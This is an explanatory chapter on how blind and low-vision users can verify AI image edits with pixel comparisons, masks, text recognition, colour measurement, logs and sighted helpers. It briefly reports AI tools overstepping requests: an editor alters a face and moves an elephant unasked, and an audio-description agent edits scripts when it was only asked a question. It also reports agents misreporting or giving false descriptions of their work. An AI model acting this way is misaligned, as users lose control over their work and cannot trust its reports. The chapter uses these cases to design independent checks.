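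These modes could conflict when a task is both urgent and important. The EditScribe participant would post the lost-cat photo unchecked in an emergency. They would probably press the hurry button too, even though a wrong phone number would matter most then. A tool could shorten its description of the picture but always read out the phone number.

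## Checks that do not rely on a model's description

An ordinary program can compare the pixels of the original and edited photos to detect an edit that changed nothing, such as EditScribe's attempt to recolour a pure white object. If some pixels have changed, checking whether they are the right ones takes more work.

### Counting changed pixels

Suppose Amanda's photo is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and Rosa, the orange cat, covers 40,000 of them. After the removal, a program finds 38,000 changed pixels in the area Rosa covered and 14,000 in the rest of the photo:

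share of the target changed = 38,000 ÷ 40,000 = 95%

share of the rest changed = 14,000 ÷ 960,000 = about 1.5%

This proves that the tool altered the photo, including nearly all of the target area. It doesn't prove that Rosa is gone, because painting her blue could give the same figures. The 2,000 unchanged pixels might be the tip of a tail that the tool missed, or spots where the new floor matches the old fur. The 1.5% amounts to 14,000 pixels, about a third of the area of a cat. The tool might have made faint changes across the carpet that no one can see, or it might have altered one solid patch, such as Elsa's head.

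A useful check would therefore report where the changes are. A program can group adjacent changed pixels and fill in a fixed sentence, such as "The largest change outside the orange cat covers 1,200 pixels at the top of the white cat." Amanda still wouldn't know that an ear was missing, but she could ask about that part of the image.

The figures also depend on the outline of the target, which a model produces in EditScribe. If that model outlined Elsa instead of the orange cat, the figures would be excellent even though the tool had removed the wrong cat.

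### When the tool redraws the whole picture

Counting changed pixels works well for software that edits one outlined object and leaves the rest alone. Many generative editors produce an entirely new picture instead. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, measured the effect with an editor called Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 edits from MagicBrush. They used a standard measure of similarity, the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

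PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ average squared difference)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Outside the area that people had marked for editing, the average was 12.1 decibels, a typical difference of about a quarter of the full range. This was partly because the pictures were small. On 160 of the edits, the editor reached 22.3 decibels at its preferred resolution, a typical difference of about 8% of the range. Even then, a plain count of changed pixels would probably be high everywhere, and Amanda would learn very little from it.

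Some of these changes are harmless, but *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor beautifying a person and moving an elephant without being asked.

A program can try to separate the two kinds of change by ignoring faint differences. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SR-Edit*, average the difference in red, green and blue at each pixel, then choose a threshold by Otsu's method. This tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the highest score:

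score = share of pixels below × share above × (gap between the two groups' averages)²

If 95% of pixels changed by an average of 3 brightness levels and the other 5% by an average of 90, a threshold between the two groups scores 0.95 × 0.05 × (90 − 3)², or about 360. A lower threshold would mix faint changes into the upper group and score less. The program then deletes isolated specks, fills small holes and discards any patch below a minimum size.

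This works because intended edits tend to form solid patches. In Wang and colleagues' test, pixels inside the marked area changed 2.3 times as much as those outside, and 7.7 times as much after the program filtered out noise. The strongest changes, which made up half of the total, formed about 100 separate pieces inside the area and nearly 1,500 outside it.

The method has a weakness as a check because it is designed to help an editor restore areas that should have stayed the same. It treats any large, solid change as part of the edit, so it would accept the moved elephant. A checking program would have to compare each patch with the area the user named. Discarding small patches is risky too, because one digit of Amanda's phone number might cover only a few hundred pixels.

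Programmers have a similar problem when they compare screenshots of a web page before and after changing its code. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a pixel comparison with no tolerance for small differences flagged every important change, such as a missing button, but also every trivial one, such as a tiny shift in position. With some tolerance, it still flagged 93% of the trivial changes and missed about 2% of the important ones. A single tolerance setting would probably do no better on photos, which have more irregular detail.

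### Locking the rest of the picture

A tool can also prevent side effects by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside a mask, the area that the edit may change. For each pixel:

final = mask × edited + (1 − mask) × original

The mask is 1 inside the area, 0 outside it, and in between along a soft edge. When Jiang and colleagues added this step, everything outside the permitted area matched the original exactly, which a pixel comparison can confirm. Similarity to MagicBrush's reference results rose from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the unedited photos scored 0.87, so a tool could have scored higher by returning them unchanged.

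A mask doesn't protect what it covers. It can also preserve something that should have changed, such as Rosa's shadow on the floor. ConserveEdit leaves a margin of eight pixels around the target to allow for shadows, which wouldn't be enough for a long shadow.

The researchers also tested automatically drawn masks in photos with a face or text nearby, and masking alone still altered the face or text in 48% of edits. ConserveEdit adds separate tests, using a face-recognition program to check that the face still looks like the same person and a text-recognition program to check the words. If an edit fails any test, the system discards it and tries again, for example with a smaller mask. This reduced the share of edits that altered the face or text to 2%, and 53% of edits succeeded within the limits. A system that combined everything into one score succeeded in 23%, mostly because it often left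 the photo unchanged.

Separate tests prevent a good result on one point from hiding a bad one on another. With a single score, a clean removal of the cat could make up for a damaged face. ConserveEdit also compares each attempt with the original photo instead of the latest version, so small changes can't build up unnoticed over several edits.

### Reading text and measuring colour

Text recognition is especially useful for Amanda's poster because she knows exactly what it should say. A program can read the phone number in the finished picture and compare it, digit by digit, with the one she typed. Text recognition also relies on a trained model, but its output is a string of characters that she can check herself. The program might misread a correct number, perhaps because the font is ornate, but it is unlikely to misread a wrong number as the right one, so a match is strong evidence that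 the poster's number is correct.

The program should also compare any text already in the photo before and after the edit, because an edit elsewhere can damage it. Even if the program reads the number correctly, the number may be too small for someone passing the poster to read, or it may cover Elsa's face. A program could check for overlap by comparing the text's position with the cat's outline.

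Measuring colour can settle some of the doubts that EditScribe's descriptions raised. If the dog's average red, green and blue values have all risen after the brightening edit, the dog is brighter, whether the model calls it white or cream.

Measurements are less reliable for naming a colour, since a white cat under a yellow lamp may well measure as cream. Averages can also hide uneven results. A bow tie that is half red and half blue would average to purple, so the program should measure several parts of the object.

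### Logs, layers and undo

Editing software can keep an operation record, which lists the operations it ran and their settings. From the entry "Removed object 2", Amanda could tell that the tool had selected Rosa, and from "Removed object 4", that it had selected Elsa. Unlike a chat model's action report, these entries come from the software that made the edit.

A log shows which operation ran, but not whether the result looks right. To build their collection of web pages, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 make one change at a time to a page's code and describe each change. Human reviewers rejected about 22% of the results, most often because the change didn't appear in the picture of the page, even though the model had changed the code and described the change accurately. A log would have recorded those edits as complete.

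Logs are also more informative for conventional operations than for generative ones. An entry such as "Brightness +30 on object 4" specifies what happened to every pixel, while "Remove the orange cat", sent to an image model, records only the request. ConserveEdit's log adds the permitted area, the measured changes, the rejected attempts and the reason for stopping. Jiang and colleagues write that people still have to judge whether the system's limits match what the user wanted.

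Other records help a user recover from a bad edit. A layer stores a change separately from the picture beneath it, so hiding the layer brings the original back. Version history stores earlier states of the file. After an undo, a pixel comparison can confirm that the photo is the same as it was before the edit.

Users can question adjustable settings more precisely than a finished picture. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes Atelier, a visual editor that turns a request like "more dramatic" into ordinary controls with suggested values. Twelve experienced editors strongly preferred getting controls this way to setting them up themselves, but they felt less in control. Some couldn't tell why the AI had suggested a particular control or value.

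In earlier interviews for the same project, eight people who used products like Photoshop and Lightroom said they handle AI edits by switching between before and after views, saving intermediate steps and reverting failures. Switching views doesn't help someone who can't see either one, and a screen reader may not be able to reach the saved steps. Lee, Kohga and colleagues (2024), in *AltCanvas*, point to Photoshop's 71 keyboard commands and to menus and dialog boxes that work badly with screen readers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A11yShape*, chose not to compare their 3D-modelling tool with Blender or Fusion 360 because those programs are "effectively unusable with screen readers".

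Users can edit in Photoshop by typing requests to ChatGPT instead of using the menus, but a reply such as "I've brightened the cat" is still only the assistant's report of its own action. An assistant would be easier to check if it also listed the operation, the object and the settings as text, and provided a way to undo the edit. Someone choosing between commercial assistants could ask for these features.

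### Working in a form the user can read

Some tools avoid part of the problem by letting the user work in text, which a screen reader can read exactly. A11yShape does this for 3D models. The user writes or requests code in OpenSCAD, a program that turns code into shapes, and GPT-4o describes the result. Four blind or low-vision programmers with no experience of 3D modelling made 12 models with it over three two-and-a-half-hour sessions.

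One participant, a man with low vision, asked for a helicopter with two sets of landing gear. The description mentioned both, but he could see only one. The code showed that both existed but weren't properly attached to the body. Code can also show how many parts a model has. Another participant got different counts from the AI for the same model, but a loop in the code that runs three times makes three propeller blades.

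The published code shows that the finished helicopter still had serious faults. The top of the body is at height 25 and the bottom of the rotor's shaft is at height 30, so the rotor floats 5 units above the body. The legs of the landing gear run from height −20 to 5, which puts them almost entirely inside the body. Participants found this kind of arithmetic hard and usually stopped once a model roughly matched their idea of it. Good descriptions weren't enough to prevent the faults, since 15 sighted people in a separate test rated the system's descriptions of other models between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. A program that checks whether parts touch or overlap might have caught them.

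A11yShape also uses a language model to list changes to the code. Zhang and colleagues consider the list reliable because the changes are small. An ordinary file-comparison program could list every changed line without the risk that a model omits or misreports one.

*ADCanvas* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Twelve blind or low-vision creators worked on three short videos, using a plain-text script with a start and end time for each line. They could ask an AI agent about the video or have it write and edit lines.

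Two of the researchers reviewed the agent's 202 responses and found errors in 22. Eighteen of these didn't match the request, usually because the agent did more than the person asked, such as editing the script when the person had only asked a question. The other four contained false information about the video. Because the script was text, participants could discover the unrequested edits for themselves. "Whoa...I did not tell you to do that," one said. Several wanted the agent to wait for permission before changing anything.

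Participants could also play each line with the video to hear whether it fitted the gap. The soundtrack gave them evidence that didn't come from the AI. One participant worked out from the sound of water that a character was washing his face. They still depended on the model for silent details, such as whether a pair of slippers looked like smiling faces.

AltCanvas combines text with sound and touch. The user builds a picture from separate objects. Each object has its own tile in a grid, which the user explores with the arrow keys. AI generates and describes the objects, but the program calculates their size, position and distance from one another. A thump marks the edge of the canvas, a spoken warning announces an overlap, and a tone rises as an object grows. Moving one object can't damage another, because they are separate images until the final step. The user can then have a generative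 model add a background and blend the scene, which might introduce new changes.

Eight blind or low-vision people made pictures with AltCanvas, and Lee and colleagues posted them raised prints to feel. Five replied, and all thought the print matched what they had imagined. One said the objects were "almost precisely how I imagined". This is encouraging, but it comes from five people judging their own work. A raised print can reveal a misplaced object, but not a wrong colour or a smear. Printing is also slow. Before building AltCanvas, the researchers interviewed blind creators who already printed drafts repeatedly to check them and hoped a new tool would let them print less.

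### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person can judge things that no pixel count covers, such as whether the floor looks natural or a stranger would recognise Elsa.

People make mistakes too, especially about fine details. *V-CAPE* (Melekhov, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2026) examined whether edited pictures of products still showed the same object accurately. After five rounds of work to agree on the standard, three trained people judged each picture and the majority decided. Their agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No vision-language model tested exceeded 65% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. People are therefore still the better judges of this kind of edit, but a quick glance is much less careful than this procedure.

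Asking someone also takes time and makes the creator less independent. Li and colleagues point out that blind creators who work with a sighted partner have to schedule their work around that partner. The partner may also notice different details from the ones the creator cares about. One blind creator in the AltCanvas interviews asked his wife where to move things, and went back to repeated printing when he was alone.

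Sharing the photo with a helper also raises a privacy concern, because it shows the inside of Amanda's home and a woman who may not want strangers to see her. Amanda could protect both by cropping the photo to the place where Rosa sat, but then the helper couldn't notice that Elsa had lost an ear. If Amanda trusts the helper with the whole photo, she should also send the original and ask what has changed before explaining what edit she asked for.

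### Checking the removal of a bowl

Suppose a user asks a tool to remove a bowl from a photo of a table, with a cup and a cereal box beside the bowl and a dog behind it. The quickest checks come first:

1. A program compares the two pictures. If they are identical, the tool has returned the original.
2. The user reads the operation record. It would reveal that the tool had selected the cup, or had blurred the bowl instead of removing it.
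3. The program looks for unchanged pixels inside the bowl's outline. A solid group of them along one edge could be a piece of rim that the tool left behind.
4. It then looks for solid patches of change outside the outline. One near the dog might mean that the edit has damaged its tail. If the tool redrew the whole photo, the program needs a threshold, and it may miss small damage.
5. Text recognition compares the words on the cereal box before and after, which would catch altered letters.
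6. Colour measurement compares the filled area with the table around it. A much darker patch could be a smear or a leftover shadow.
7. A sighted person looks at both pictures. She might find that the tool has replaced the bowl with a plate the colour of the table, which could pass all the earlier checks.

For a picture the user is sending to a friend, the first four checks might be enough. If any check reveals a fault, the user can undo the edit, confirm that the original is back, and try again.
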